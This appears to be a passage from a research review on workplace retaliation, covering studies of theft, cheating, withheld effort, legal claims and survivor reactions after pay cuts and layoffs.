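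Researchers distinguish excuses from justifications. A manager who gives an excuse admits the outcome is bad but denies responsibility, for example by blaming a lost contract. A manager who gives a justification accepts responsibility but argues that the decision was not so bad, perhaps because it prevented layoffs. Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, combined 54 samples and found that explanations strongly improved people's reactions, and that excuses worked better than justifications. Fairness theory predicts that excuses will work better, because people have less reason to blame a manager they believe had no choice.

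This result is limited evidence about theft in particular, because the meta-analysis also counted complaints, anger, blame and stress as retaliation. It also doesn't explain the difference between Greenberg's plants, since both speakers blamed the lost contracts. The president added a justification, an apology and evidence. The evidence may have mattered most, since Bobocel and Zdaniuk conclude that an explanation helps only if people find it adequate and sincere. Employees with little trust in management are less likely to believe even an honest explanation.

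### Cheating when others earn more

The factory workers could compare their reduced pay with what they had earned a week earlier. John, Loewenstein and Rick (2014), in *Cheating more for less*, tested whether people also cheat because someone else earns more. Participants answered trivia questions, reported their own scores, and earned either 5 or 25 cents a point. Half of them knew about the other pay rate.

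Participants earning 25 cents a point gained five times as much from a false point as those earning 5 cents, so self-interest alone would lead them to cheat more. CBIA's *Employees Might Cheat More for Less* (2014) reports that they did cheat slightly more when nobody knew about the other rate. When participants knew about both rates, those earning 5 cents cheated more.

A second experiment tested whether knowing that a higher pay rate exists is enough to prompt cheating. Some low-paid participants heard that other people in the room were earning more. Others heard that a higher rate existed but that everyone in their session would get the lower one. The first group cheated more than the second, which cheated little. Having a better-paid person nearby seems to matter more than knowing that one could have earned more.

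This supports Adams's view that people judge their pay by comparison with others. Random assignment also rules out the explanation that dishonest people simply end up in badly paid jobs. The stakes were tiny, though, and nobody risked being fired. A warehouse worker who finds out that a colleague earns $2 an hour more can also ask for a raise or look for another job, but participants in the experiment could do neither.

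Wilkin and Connelly (2015), in *Green with envy and nerves of steel*, also randomly assigned people to fair or unfair pay and then measured how much they stole. They tested whether anger, disappointment or envy explained the link between unfair pay and theft, and found that envy did. Bauer and Spector, by contrast, found a clear link between anger and theft in their survey. People may envy a better-paid coworker without blaming anyone for the difference, so some theft over pay may not depend on the blame and anger in the standard account of retaliation.

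### Wages and theft in stores and restaurants

Over longer periods, employees in better-paying stores also steal less. In *Can Wages Buy Honesty?*, Chen and Sandino (2012) compared convenience stores by how much they paid relative to competing stores. Stores that paid relatively more had less shrinkage and smaller cash shortages, even after the analysis controlled for differences in employees, monitoring and the local economy. Coworkers in these stores were also less likely to steal goods together. The main data covered more than 250 stores in 31 chains in 2004 and 2005, according to strategy+business' *Paying for Employee Honesty*.

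The Journalist's Resource reports a calculation, based on one mid-sized chain, that a raise of $1 an hour would cost $16,285 a year and prevent $6,362 of theft, or 39% of the cost. That amount would cover the raise for about eight full-time employees, so the figures probably describe a single store. Hollinger concludes that higher wages would essentially pay for themselves. Chen and Sandino claim more cautiously that a raise pays off if benefits such as lower turnover and greater effort cover the other 61%.

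Fairness is only one possible reason for the link. A cashier who earns $1 an hour more than the store across the street pays has more to lose if caught. Better-paying stores can also choose more carefully among applicants, and may hire more honest people. Comparing stores cannot fully separate these explanations from fairness. Hollinger and Clark asked employees directly about fairness and found that those who felt fairly paid were less likely to admit stealing. But people who steal may call their pay unfair to excuse themselves.

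An experiment at a call center gives stronger evidence that pay can affect misconduct. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* (Flory, Leibbrandt and List, 2016) compared fixed wages with pay based on performance relative to coworkers. The competitive scheme raised productivity, but it also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of coworkers. An unexpected bonus substantially reduced this misbehavior, possibly because the workers were returning a favor. However, the competition gave workers a reason to cheat even if they thought their pay was fair, so not all misconduct over pay is retaliation.

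*Correlates of Employee Theft* (Shapiro, Klebe Trevino and Victor, 1995) surveyed employees at 18 fast-food restaurants where theft was a problem, asking how much theft they had observed and how fair they considered their pay, the company's procedures and their personal treatment. Observed theft was related to the perceived fairness of procedures and to how deviant employees considered stealing. Pay fairness, personal treatment and job satisfaction did not significantly improve the prediction of observed theft.

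Unfair pay may still affect theft. If nearly everyone at the restaurants earned a similar low wage, ratings of pay fairness may have varied too little to predict theft. Employees were also reporting thefts they had seen, and they may not have shared the thieves' opinions about fairness. An honest cook who watches a manager ignore a coworker's stealing might well conclude that the restaurant's procedures are unfair, in which case the theft would have caused the low fairness rating.

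### Taking what is owed, punishing the employer or needing money

Greenberg offers two explanations for the missing inventory. The workers may have been taking what they thought the company owed them, or they may have wanted the company to lose something, whether or not they gained by it. Greenberg did not ask them, because questions about motives might have revealed that someone was studying theft. A third possibility is that workers stole because they needed the money.

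Some workers explain theft as taking what they are owed. Greenberg cites research by Gerald Mars, who found that dockworkers saw theft as an addition to their wages that exploitative employers owed them. The trivia experiments also fit this explanation, since the low-paid participants cheated in a way that raised their earnings. In a related experiment, *When Foul Play Seems Fair* reports that people were more dishonest after they failed to get the earnings they deserved.

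If workers steal to recover what they think they are owed, they should take things that are useful to them and stop once they have recovered that amount. Greenberg could not test either prediction with the factory data, because he had no dollar figures and no evidence that the missing items were useful to anyone.

People who want to punish someone may do harm even when they gain nothing from it. *Dishonest helping and harming after (un)fair treatment* (Leib, Moran and Shalvi, 2019) tested this with a game in which one person decided how much money another received. The recipient could then lie to raise or lower the first person's pay. Only recipients who had been treated unfairly lied to lower it, and not all of them did. Those who did tended to be angry and disappointed. Overall, lying to help the other person was more common than lying to harm them.

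The same pay cut caused different amounts of theft in the two plants. If need were the only motive, how politely the company announced the cut should not have mattered. Need also cannot explain why people in the trivia experiments cheated more when someone in the room earned more. Still, it may explain why shrinkage rose in Plant A while the fairness scores barely changed. The promise of no layoffs may also have eased financial worries in Plant A, so fairness may not fully explain the difference between the plants.

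A later experiment by Greenberg tested whether it matters whose money people take. Ohio State University's *Nearly Any Employee May Be Willing To Steal From Their Companies* (2002) reports that 270 customer service workers stayed after work to fill in an hour-long survey. The researchers had promised "fair compensation" but offered $2 to workers who normally earned almost $10 an hour. They left each worker alone to take the $2 from a bowl of pennies. Nearly half took more than 200 pennies, but the average theft was only about 20 cents. All the workers were underpaid, so the experiment does not show how many would have taken extra after fair pay.

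An extra 20 cents barely reduces a shortfall of almost $8, but a worker would have had to carry off about 1,000 pennies to get a normal hour's pay. Some workers heard that the money came from the managers running the survey and not from the company, and almost none of them stole, although taking the managers' own money would have been a way to punish the people in charge. Greenberg argues that the workers felt wronged but did not want to hurt an individual, and that taking money from a "faceless company" did not seem to hurt anyone.

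## Pay cuts, small slights and withheld effort

Few workers who feel cheated have the chance to take unattended cash, but nearly all of them can work more slowly, take longer breaks or call in sick. Withholding effort is also safer than theft, because an employer can seldom prove that somebody could have done more.

Withheld effort is hard to interpret. Suppose an electronics store cuts the commission on a television from $40 to $20, and one of its salesmen starts selling fewer. He may be retaliating against the store. He may also have decided that $20 isn't worth skipping lunch for, and he might have decided the same if he thought the cut was fair. Economists call this shirking, which means doing less than the employer wants because the reward isn't worth the extra effort. Or the salesman may simply have low morale and find it hard to care about his work, without wishing the store any harm.

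Shirking depends on what extra work earns and on the risk of losing the job, so a pay cut that affects neither shouldn't cause it. A shirker also has no reason to work just as hard for less money, but someone who wants to punish an employer may do so, and may stop punishing them once they make amends. Low morale is harder to distinguish from retaliation because both can start with the same disappointment and last for months.

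### A wage cut that left incentives unchanged

*Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* (Kube, Maréchal and Puppe, 2010) reports the cleanest test of how pay cuts affect work. The researchers put up posters offering one six-hour day of data entry, cataloguing a library at a German university, at a projected wage of €15 an hour. When the workers arrived, an assistant told some that they would get €10 an hour, others €20, and the rest the €15 they expected. The assistant gave no reason for the changes, and nobody asked for one. The 68 workers did not know they were in an experiment, and they worked in separate rooms, so they had little chance to compare pay.

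The table shows the average results. The last two columns come from adding up the individual results that Kube and colleagues published.

| Hourly pay | Books entered | Share of entries without errors | Faultless entries | Wages per faultless entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €15, as expected | 219 | 84% | 185 | €0.49 |
| Cut to €10 | 173 | 90% | 156 | €0.38 |
| Raised to €20 | 219 | 88% | 192 | €0.63 |

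Workers whose pay fell entered 21% fewer books than those who got the pay they expected. They also made fewer mistakes, probably because they typed more slowly, so they produced only about 15% fewer error-free entries.

Weaker incentives cannot explain the drop. Everyone earned a fixed hourly wage, so workers earned nothing extra for an additional book at any of the three rates. The posters advertised a one-day job, so nobody could win more work by making a good impression. Hardship is also an unlikely explanation, because the €10 wage was low only compared with the €15 the workers had expected. German universities usually paid student helpers about €8 an hour, and these workers had earned about €10.50 on average in their last jobs.

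Equity theory predicts that underpaid workers will do less work, but it predicts a larger drop than this one. After a one-third pay cut, a worker would have to do one-third less to restore the expected ratio of pay to effort.

The experiment is less useful for distinguishing retaliation from low morale. Workers could have damaged the library by typing in false titles, which would have been hard to notice, yet their error rate fell. They seem to have done less work without sabotaging the catalogue, either to get even or perhaps because they were disappointed and couldn't get interested in the job. Whatever the reason, the gap between the two groups narrowed only from 13 books in the first 90 minutes to 10 in the last 90.

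The raise to €20 had no detectable effect on output, possibly because €15 was already generous and workers who got €20 did not feel they owed the library anything. However, in similar experiments by Kube and colleagues with an expected wage of €12, a 20% raise still did not significantly increase output. A non-monetary gift of equal value did, so the workers could evidently have done more. Kube and colleagues also suggest that people react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size, which other experiments support.

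The wage cut still saved the library money. The library paid a third less and got about 15% fewer error-free entries, so each error-free entry cost €0.38 instead of €0.49. An employer who never needs the same workers again may therefore profit from treating them badly. This is less likely to work with employees who stay for years.

### When a pay change also weakens incentives

Pay changes in companies are harder to interpret because they often alter how much employees earn for extra work. In *A Pay Change and Its Long-term Consequences*, Friebel and Krueger (2022) studied a recruitment firm in Germany whose consultants earned about a third of their pay from commission. In October 2009, the firm's international management moved two divisions onto the pay scheme already used by two others, which had slightly higher fixed wages and lower commissions.

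Consultants could work out how the new scheme would affect them. If they kept performing as before, the most successful fifth would lose about €300 a month and the least successful fifth would gain about €115. The average loss would be 3.5%. Management said the change would make it easier to move between divisions and build a long-term career, but many consultants were frustrated, especially the top performers.

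Friebel and Krueger compared the affected divisions with the unaffected ones before and after the change. Output fell by roughly 30%, or somewhat more on some estimates. The firm's computer system also recorded consultants' activity, so the researchers could observe effort as well as results. Consultants in the affected divisions found 32% fewer vacancies, held 30% fewer client meetings and identified 27% fewer candidates. They also missed about 0.8 more days of work a month. Because they earned less commission, their pay fell by 19%, far more than the new scheme alone would have cost them.

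A lower commission gives people a reason to work less even if they have no grievance. Only the consultants who could expect to lose from the change reduced their output, while the others' output did not rise. This suggests resentment, but it doesn't rule out that they worked less because the extra work paid less. The top performers lost the most, and the firm had cut commissions most on the high monthly revenues that they were most likely to reach.

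A better test looks at people who never experienced the change. Friebel and Krueger compared consultants who had worked under the old commission with later recruits who had only worked under the new one, again using the other divisions to allow for general trends. If a lower commission by itself led people to work less, the new recruits should have performed worse, but they did not do detectably worse once the analysis allowed for trends in each industry. The two groups might have differed in other ways, but the old commission had probably not attracted better applicants, because most recruits were new to the job and knew little about how good they would be at it.

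The researchers followed the firm for three years after the change. Revenue in the affected divisions stayed lower for about two years, and the gap closed as the consultants who had experienced the change left. Excluding everyone who quit in the first ten months made little difference, so the drop was not just due to people working less until they found another job. Friebel and Krueger could not rule out that some consultants were acting strategically instead of out of resentment. Employees who expect to deal with an employer for years can reduce their effort to punish it for breaking a promise and deter it from doing so again. They estimate that the firm would need about ten years to recover what it lost, even with low interest rates and steady growth.

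Other employees have responded to a pay cut by leaving. In *Employee Responses to Compensation Changes* (2021), Jason Sandvik and colleagues studied a sales call center where a new commission scheme cut affected workers' take-home pay by an average of 7%. The most productive workers became much more likely to quit, but those who stayed worked almost as well as before. Friebel and Krueger suggest that call centers supervise their staff more closely than the recruitment firm did, so employees have less freedom to slow down.

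Even closely supervised employees can do harm through the quality of their work. In *Counterproductive Worker Behavior After a Pay Cut*, Coviello, Deserranno and Persico (2020) studied a call center where sales representatives sold parts for a large American retailer. The representatives earned an hourly wage plus a commission based on their net sales (sales minus refunds) and their conversion rate (the share of calls that led to a sale). In 2014, the company unexpectedly raised the sales targets, so representatives who performed as before would have earned about 13% less. The comparison group was customer representatives in the same call center, who mainly dealt with complaints and earned only an hourly wage.

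After the change, some sales representatives quit. Others handled as many calls, spent as long on them and sold as much as before, but their customers returned more of what they bought. Refunds rose within two weeks and stayed higher for the remaining 14 weeks of the study. The representatives lost commission on the returned goods, so their earnings fell by 28% in total.

Coviello and colleagues argue that this was not ordinary shirking, because the representatives were making things worse for themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a representative usually sells $1,000 of parts a day and customers return $100 of them, for net sales of $900. After the cut, she decides that $810 is enough. She could sell $900 of parts with her usual care, accept the usual 10% in returns, and save effort on both selling and giving advice. If she instead sells $1,000 of parts but lets returns rise to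 $190, she also nets $810, but she does as much selling as before and wastes part of that effort.

A sale counted toward the conversion rate even if the customer later returned the item, so the representatives might have had a selfish reason to sell unsuitable parts. However, the conversion rate did not rise. Managers may also notice weak sales more readily than refunds, which would make careless advice a safer way to slack off. Coviello and colleagues argue that their conclusion holds, with minor changes, even if the company punishes one kind of slacking more than the other.

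Managers believed that representatives were deliberately selling the wrong items to protest the new targets. Coviello and colleagues had no conclusive evidence about motive, and a demoralized representative who no longer bothered to ask what a customer needed could cause the same refunds. Some of the evidence suggests a shared protest. Representatives who did not cause extra refunds at first were more likely to start if many of their teammates had done so, whereas quitting did not seem to spread through teams. People who caused extra refunds were also less likely to quit, as one would expect if protesting and leaving were alternatives. Long-serving employees caused only slightly more refunds and were no more likely to quit than before, while both refunds and quitting rose sharply among newer employees.

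### Late birthday gifts and sick days

People may withhold effort even when they have lost no money. At a chain of about 250 shops, managers were supposed to give each employee a greeting card and a gift card on their birthday, but sometimes gave them late. *The Lower Boundary of Workplace Mistreatment* (Hodor, Eldor and Cappelli, 2025) compared employees whose gifts came late with those whose gifts came on time. A late gift increased absence by more than 50% and reduced working time by more than two hours a month.

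The percentage is large mainly because employees rarely called in sick. In *Workplace Insult*, an earlier version of the study, Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli report that the average employee took 0.45 sick days a month. A 50% increase would bring that to about 0.68, or one extra sick day every four or five months. Delays in that version lasted up to 60 days, so at this rate most employees whose gift was late would not have taken an extra sick day before it arrived.

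The change in working hours is similarly small. Employees averaged about 119 hours a month, so losing two hours is a reduction of less than 2%. These comparisons are approximate because the averages include employees with very short hours, whom the researchers left out of their main analysis. The earlier version also estimated a smaller increase in absence, of 38%. Even a small effect can be worth avoiding when a manager only has to hand over a gift the company has already paid for.

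Weaker incentives are an unlikely explanation, because the delay did not change anyone's wages or the value of the gift. Employees could take up to three sick days a month without a doctor's note, but only at half pay. They gave up some money for the time off, although a day off may well have been worth more to them than the half day's pay they lost.

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, calls the absences a form of revenge. Hodor and colleagues attribute them more cautiously to an emotional response to mistreatment. Delays within a five-day window had no effect, and absence returned to normal once employees received their gifts. This return to normal is consistent with employees ending their retaliation once their manager had made amends, but the gifts may also have simply improved their mood.

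The comparison depends on the delays having nothing to do with the employees themselves. Managers said they were busy or forgot, and none said they had delayed a gift as punishment. In the earlier version, employees who got late gifts were similar to the others in age, job and other characteristics. Employees with birthdays in the first half of the month were more likely to get their gifts late, apparently because managers were busier then.

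Even so, absence might cause some of the delay. A manager cannot hand a gift to someone who is at home sick, so an employee who is ill after their birthday will wait longer and receive the gift only after returning to work. The earlier version found no difference in sick leave during the birthday month, so illness is unlikely to have started most of the delays, but illness in the following month could have prolonged some of them.

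Eldor and colleagues also found that employees waiting for a gift received 44% fewer awards for exceptional effort. This is weaker evidence that they were making less effort, because the managers responsible for the gifts also hand out the awards. A manager who is too busy to remember a birthday may also be too busy to reward good service.

### Police work, tires and harm to the public

Withheld effort can also harm people outside the organization. Mas (2006), in *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance*, studied how New Jersey police worked after pay disputes. The police could not legally strike. If they and their city could not agree on a raise, each side submitted a final offer and an arbitrator had to choose one. On average the police asked for 7.7% and the cities offered 6.1%, so even officers who lost usually got a raise.

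The study covered 383 cases in 255 cities between 1978 and 1996. In the months after the decision, police who had won solved 12% more crimes per resident by arrest than police who had lost. In the study's average city, with about 21,000 residents, that is roughly three more solved crimes a month. Reported crime was about 5.5% higher after a loss. People arrested after a loss were also less likely to go to jail and got shorter sentences, even for the same charges, which suggests that officers may have helped prosecutors less.

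The two groups of cities had similar crime and arrest rates before arbitration, so arbitrators do not seem to have been ruling against police who were already doing poorly. When the police lost, their performance also depended on how much they had asked for. Suppose two police departments both get a 6% raise, but one had asked for 7% and the other for 9%. Mas's results imply that performance will drop further in the department that asked for 9%. Ordinary shirking cannot explain the difference, because the value of the job depends on the raise officers receive, which is the same in both departments. When the police won, the size of the city's rejected offer made no difference to their performance, an asymmetry similar to the one in the library experiment.

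Officers may have made fewer arrests to punish the city, or because they were disappointed and less motivated. Police contracts lasted about two years, so officers could also have been putting pressure on the city before the next negotiation. Kube and colleagues raise this kind of bargaining as a general problem with studies of continuing jobs, and they limited their library job to a single day partly to avoid it.

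A labor dispute at the tire maker Bridgestone/Firestone may have contributed to deaths. In early 1994, the company asked workers at several American plants, including one in Decatur, Illinois, to accept rotating 12-hour shifts and 30% lower pay for new employees. The workers went on strike in July, and the company hired replacements. In May 1995, the union offered to return to work, but the company called the strikers back only gradually, often to work alongside their replacements. The two sides did not agree on a contract until December 1996.

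In 2000, the company recalled 14.4 million tires after a series of accidents, many caused by the tread coming off. Krueger and Mas (2002), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, found that tires made in Decatur during the dispute failed more often than tires made there before or after it, and more often than tires from other plants. They estimate that the extra defects caused more than 40 deaths.

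Complaints were most common about tires made in early 1994, when the company was demanding concessions, and from late 1995 to mid-1996, when replacement workers and returning strikers worked side by side. Tires from the first months of the strike drew relatively few complaints, even after the researchers allowed for how many the plant produced. This timing doesn't fit the explanation that the replacements lacked experience. The long shifts may have caused fatigue, but they started during the strike, so they cannot explain the earlier defects.

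Firestone blamed some of the accidents on the design of the Ford Explorer and on the tire pressure that Ford recommended. Krueger and Mas checked this with the company's own laboratory tests, which ran tires at increasing speeds, under the same load and pressure, until they burst. Tires made at Decatur during the dispute burst about 17 miles sooner than expected from the plant's later tires and from tires made elsewhere. The car and the driver cannot explain that gap. All of the tires still passed the standard for their speed rating.

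The evidence supports a link between the dispute and poor quality better than it supports any particular motive, and it doesn't show that workers built bad tires on purpose. The union complained that returning strikers got the hardest jobs on the worst machines, so some may have made mistakes in unfamiliar work. Others may have been too angry to concentrate, or may have refused to help the replacements beside them. Inspectors may also have become less careful. Krueger and Mas describe their evidence as circumstantial and warn against generalizing from one company.

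### When people accept a pay cut

Some pay cuts have little effect on effort. Coviello and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and others in which people stuffing envelopes worked just as hard after an unexpected wage cut. This is a direct exception to the library result, since both jobs were simple and both cuts were unexpected. Friebel and Krueger cite a study by Darin Lee and Nicholas Rupp that checked whether flight delays increased after airlines cut their pilots' pay and found little sign of a negative reaction. However, delays are a crude measure of effort because pilots can't control many of the causes.

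People may also accept a cut because they think it is necessary. UNSW Business School's *Facing pay cuts in a crisis, employees focus on ‘greater good’* describes an experiment by Suyun Wu, Mandy Cheng and Di Yang that imitated a company in an economic crisis. Participants worked in pairs for a fixed wage and could see how well their partner was doing. After they had worked for some time at full pay, the researchers announced that economic conditions had worsened and pay would fall in the next period. Participants could get their normal pay back if together they worked hard enough to get the company through the crisis.

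Some pairs took equal cuts, while in others the size of each person's cut depended on their earlier performance. Participants considered the performance-based cuts fairer, and only equal cuts reduced a pair's performance. The difference came from the weaker performers, who did better when the cuts depended on performance. The stronger performers did about equally well under both schemes. After the crisis ended and normal pay returned, participants performed better than they had before the cut.

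The researchers conclude that people do not hold a grudge over a temporary cut that they see as legitimate. The experiment gives only limited support for this, because participants could also restore their pay by working hard. Practice may explain some of the later improvement, since the library workers also got faster during the day whatever they earned. Performance dropped after equal cuts, which shows that participants did not accept every cut.

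The results still fit those from Greenberg's factories, where theft rose less at the plant whose president explained that a temporary cut would save jobs. The library workers got no explanation for their lower wage and could do nothing to restore it.

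## Layoffs and the reactions of those dismissed and those who stay

The company Greenberg studied cut pay to avoid layoffs. A company that dismisses people instead may face retaliation from both those who leave and those who stay. Those who leave have lost their income, and may think the company picked the wrong person or treated them badly on the way out. They can no longer retaliate by slowing down or calling in sick, but they can sue. Those who stay have lost nothing so far, but they may resent what happened to their colleagues and still have many chances to withhold effort.

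### Legal claims by dismissed workers

Lind, Greenberg and colleagues (2000), in *The Winding Road from Employee to Complainant*, interviewed 996 people who had recently lost their jobs. Those who felt fairly treated rarely filed a wrongful-termination claim, a legal claim that the dismissal was unlawful. Joel Brockner (2006), in *Why It's So Hard to Be Fair*, gives the filing rates as 1% among those who saw the process as highly fair and 17% among those who saw little fairness in it.

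Brockner also estimates what this difference costs. If an employer spends $80,000 defending each claim, a gap of 16 percentage points comes to $12,800 for every person dismissed, or $1.28 million for every 100. That assumes fair treatment accounts for the whole gap, which it probably doesn't. A company that dismisses people illegally may well do it rudely too, and people preparing a case have reason to dwell on the worst moments. A person with no severance pay and no new job also needs the money more and may also remember the dismissal more bitterly, although job loss alone can't explain why only some people filed claims, since everyone in the study had lost a job.

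*The "Litigation Mentality" in Organizations* compares self-interest and fairness as reasons to sue, using a survey of 141 people who still had jobs. Whether they would consider going to court depended mainly on how fair they thought the organization's rules and procedures were. However, many people who consider suing never file.

In *Toward an understanding of employment discrimination claiming*, Goldman surveyed 439 dismissed workers at unemployment offices about their actual decisions on whether to claim discrimination. Goldman combines fairness with the theory that people rely partly on those around them to decide what an event means. Someone who at first accepted a dismissal may call it discrimination after talking to indignant friends. The friends would then have encouraged both the sense of injustice and the claim, so a correlation between the two would overstate the effect of the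 employer's conduct.

A legal claim can be both retaliation and a justified complaint. It is one of the few lawful ways for a dismissed worker to hurt a former employer, who must spend money and time responding. Suppose a warehouse dismisses a 58-year-old packer by text message and keeps younger packers with worse records. He may sue because the text humiliated him and still be right that the company discriminated against him. His wish to get even doesn't affect whether the company broke the law. A court or government agency decides that on the evidence after hearing the employer's side, whereas a worker who wrecks a machine gives the employer no chance to respond first.

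The number of claims is therefore a poor measure of misconduct by workers. A low number isn't always a good sign either. A courteous dismissal may leave people with nothing to complain about, but it may also discourage some of them from claiming what they are legally entitled to.

### Guilt and blame among those who stay

Researchers call people who keep their jobs after a layoff "survivors." From 1985 on, Brockner and colleagues studied them in laboratory experiments, which *Goodbye or Identify* (van Dick, Drzensky and Heinz, 2016) summarizes. A participant did a proofreading task alongside someone secretly working with the researchers. The researchers then sent that person away, claiming there was a problem with room scheduling. In most of these experiments, the participants worked harder afterwards.

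Brockner proposed that the participants who stayed performed better out of guilt. In the terms of equity theory, they were now overpaid compared with the person sent away. In one experiment their performance fell instead, but only when the dismissed person got little compensation and the participants identified strongly with that person.

Nobody in those experiments had chosen to dismiss anyone. In Drzensky and Heinz's *The Hidden Costs of Downsizing* (2016), a participant played the employer and chose whether to lay someone off, which the employer could gain by doing. After a layoff, the remaining employees cut their performance by 43%. According to Drzensky and Heinz's summary for LSE's business blog, the 400 participants were all students in Frankfurt, the drop was largest among those who thought the employer was raising profits at the workers' expense, and it disappeared in a version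 where chance decided whether somebody had to go.

Van Dick, Drzensky and Heinz ran a related experiment with 80 people and published the procedure in full. Each employer had three employees, who spent two ten-minute periods moving sliders to the middle of a bar on a computer screen. Employees got a fixed €8 a period, and the employer got €0.03 for each correct slider. Between the periods, the employer could collect €5 by laying off one employee, chosen by a roll of dice. Twelve of the 20 employers laid someone off.

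Employees who survived a layoff completed an average of 71 sliders in the first period and 45 in the second. Where the employer laid nobody off, the average rose from 65 to 78, probably because employees had got better at the task. Employers did not see individual results before deciding on layoffs, so they could not have been reacting to lazy employees.

On these averages, laying somebody off was only slightly more profitable than keeping all three employees. An employer who kept all three earned about €6.98 in the second period, while one who laid somebody off earned about €7.68, including the €5. If the two survivors had worked as hard as employees elsewhere, the employer would have earned €9.65. The survivors' reaction therefore eliminated nearly three quarters of the potential gain. In the larger experiment, differences in the employers' choices depended largely on how they expected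 their employees to react.

These experiments separate unfairness well from the usual alternative explanations. Survivors had the same wage and task as before, and they had no reason to fear losing their own jobs because the second period was the last. Pity for the dismissed person is also an unlikely cause of the drop, because survivors in the random version had as much reason for pity.

It is less clear whether the survivors wanted to punish the employer. They earned nothing for extra sliders and could browse the internet instead, so even a mild dislike of the employer might have made them stop. Van Dick and colleagues argue that survivors worked less because they no longer identified with the employer. Measured identification did fall after a layoff, but the researchers measured it at the end of the second period, and somebody who had just spent ten minutes browsing might well play down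 any tie to the employer to justify it. The link between identification and performance was also statistically weak once the analysis controlled for the layoff itself (p = .08).

### The call-center experiment

*Measuring the indirect effects of adverse employer behaviour on worker productivity* (Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues, 2020) tested the same reaction in a real job. An earlier version, *Measuring Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behavior on Worker Productivity* (Heinz, Jeworrek and colleagues, 2017), describes the method. The researchers rented a call center in Germany for eight weeks and hired 195 people to conduct a telephone survey about refugees and volunteering. Each worker had two shifts of three and a half hours, a week apart, for €40 a shift. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

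In two of the three groups, the researchers dropped about a fifth of the workers after the first shift. One of these groups learned only that there would be fewer staff. The other found a note on their desks saying that the employer had laid off some of their colleagues, chosen at random, to reduce costs. (The researchers later paid the dismissed workers the promised €40 for answering a questionnaire.) The table shows how the remaining workers reacted. The last column gives their average satisfaction, from 0 to 10, with the managers' behavior toward colleagues.

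| What workers learned before the second shift | Change in calls made, from about 90 in the first shift | Satisfaction with treatment of colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | −6.6 | 9.3 |
| 20% fewer staff | −6.8 | 9.3 |
| 20% fewer staff, because of random layoffs to cut costs | −17.1 | 8.7 |

Heinz and colleagues estimate that news of the layoffs cut the number of calls by about 12%, and time on the phone by about as much. The workers made their first call about 8 minutes later than the others and their last one about 12 minutes earlier, but they did not take longer breaks. They also seem to have tried less hard to persuade people to take part. In the second shift, 15.3% of their answered calls led to a completed interview, compared with 20.4% in the group that knew only about the smaller staff.

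The group with fewer staff is the better comparison. Three quarters of the workers who heard of no changes did the job in the first two weeks, before the other groups started, so anything that changed at the call center over the eight weeks could have affected the comparison with them. The difference in calls is also clearer against the group with fewer staff (p = .03) than against the group that heard of no changes (p = .07).

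The researchers designed the job to rule out fear as an explanation for the drop. The advertisement and later messages stated that there would be no further work, and everyone received their wages at the start of each shift. When asked afterwards, 94% said they had believed there would be no more work. Extra workload cannot explain the drop either, because each worker had a list of numbers too long to finish and the group with fewer staff worked no less than the group with no changes. The remaining workers also lost no income.

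The evidence that the workers reacted to unfairness is weaker. Their satisfaction with how managers treated colleagues fell by only 0.6 points, which was not quite significant in the simplest test, and about a quarter of them did not answer the questionnaire. Those who did rated the managers' competence and their own treatment as highly as the other groups did.

The researchers also asked 212 outsiders, all students, to rate the fairness of layoffs out of 10. Random layoffs by a company in no financial danger scored 2.7 on average. The score was 4.3 if the company's survival was at stake and 5.0 if a safe company mostly laid off its least productive workers. In addition, 43 human resources managers predicted how many calls the workers would make after the layoffs. Their average guess was 74.5, and the true figure was 75.3. Once they knew the results, 77% chose unfairness from a list of five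 possible reasons for the drop. This makes unfairness a more plausible explanation, but a manager's guess about why strangers worked less is weak evidence of their motives, so the 2020 article calls the evidence on this point suggestive.

As in the studies of pay cuts, low morale could explain the drop just as well as retaliation. Everyone had already been paid, so leaving 12 minutes early carried almost no risk in either case. A permanent employee with a mortgage might have stayed until the end of the shift.

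The layoffs would have been a bad deal for an ordinary company, because the employer saved 20% of its wages but lost about 30% of its calls, assuming the dismissed workers would have made as many calls as the rest. The library in the experiment by Kube and colleagues got a better deal from its pay cut, because the workers who slowed down were also the ones being paid less.

Workers do not always react to how an employer treats their colleagues. Heinz and colleagues cite a field experiment by Alain Cohn and others in which people worked in pairs and the employer cut only one partner's pay. The other partner worked as hard as before, possibly because they did not consider the cut unfair, though the researchers did not ask them about this.

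### Fear for one's own job

After a layoff, the employees who stay may fear for their own jobs, and that fear can make them work harder. Brockner, Grover and colleagues (1992), in *Layoffs, job insecurity, and survivors' work effort*, found that effort among these survivors followed an inverted U. It was highest at moderate insecurity and lower among people who felt either very safe or very insecure. The pattern was clearest among those who most needed the income. One plausible reason is that extra effort seems worthwhile only when a job is in danger but can still be saved. A bookkeeper who expects the whole office to close by spring, for example, gains little by staying late.

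In laboratory and field evidence from Brockner, Grover and colleagues' *Threat of future layoffs, self-esteem, and survivors' reactions* (1993), worry about more layoffs was more likely to lead to motivation to work among people with low self-esteem than among those with high self-esteem.

Fear and resentment can therefore have opposite effects on output. If resentment lowers a company's output by 12% and fear raises it by the same amount, a manager who looks only at the totals will conclude that nobody minded. The call center workers had no such fear to mask their reaction, so the case is a good test of resentment, but it doesn't reliably show how much output an ordinary employer would lose.

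Field studies of survivors cannot separate these influences as cleanly, but they cover people with more at stake. Brockner, Konovsky and colleagues (1994), in *Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors*, studied dismissed workers, survivors, and people who knew they would soon lose their jobs. In all three groups, reactions depended on the combination of how bad the outcome was and how fair the procedures seemed, which is consistent with Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review. In Brockner, Spreitzer and colleagues' *Perceived Control as an Antidote to the Negative Effects of Layoffs*, feeling threatened harmed survivors' performance less if they felt they had some control.

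Layoffs also change the work itself. Van Dick and colleagues describe a comparison of two Korean banks. One cut its staff from 13,000 to 10,000, while the other went from 8,000 to about 4,000 and also reduced pay. Employees at the second bank felt much less attached to their employer. Most of the difference came from changes in their daily work, such as fewer chances of promotion, rather than directly from the layoffs.

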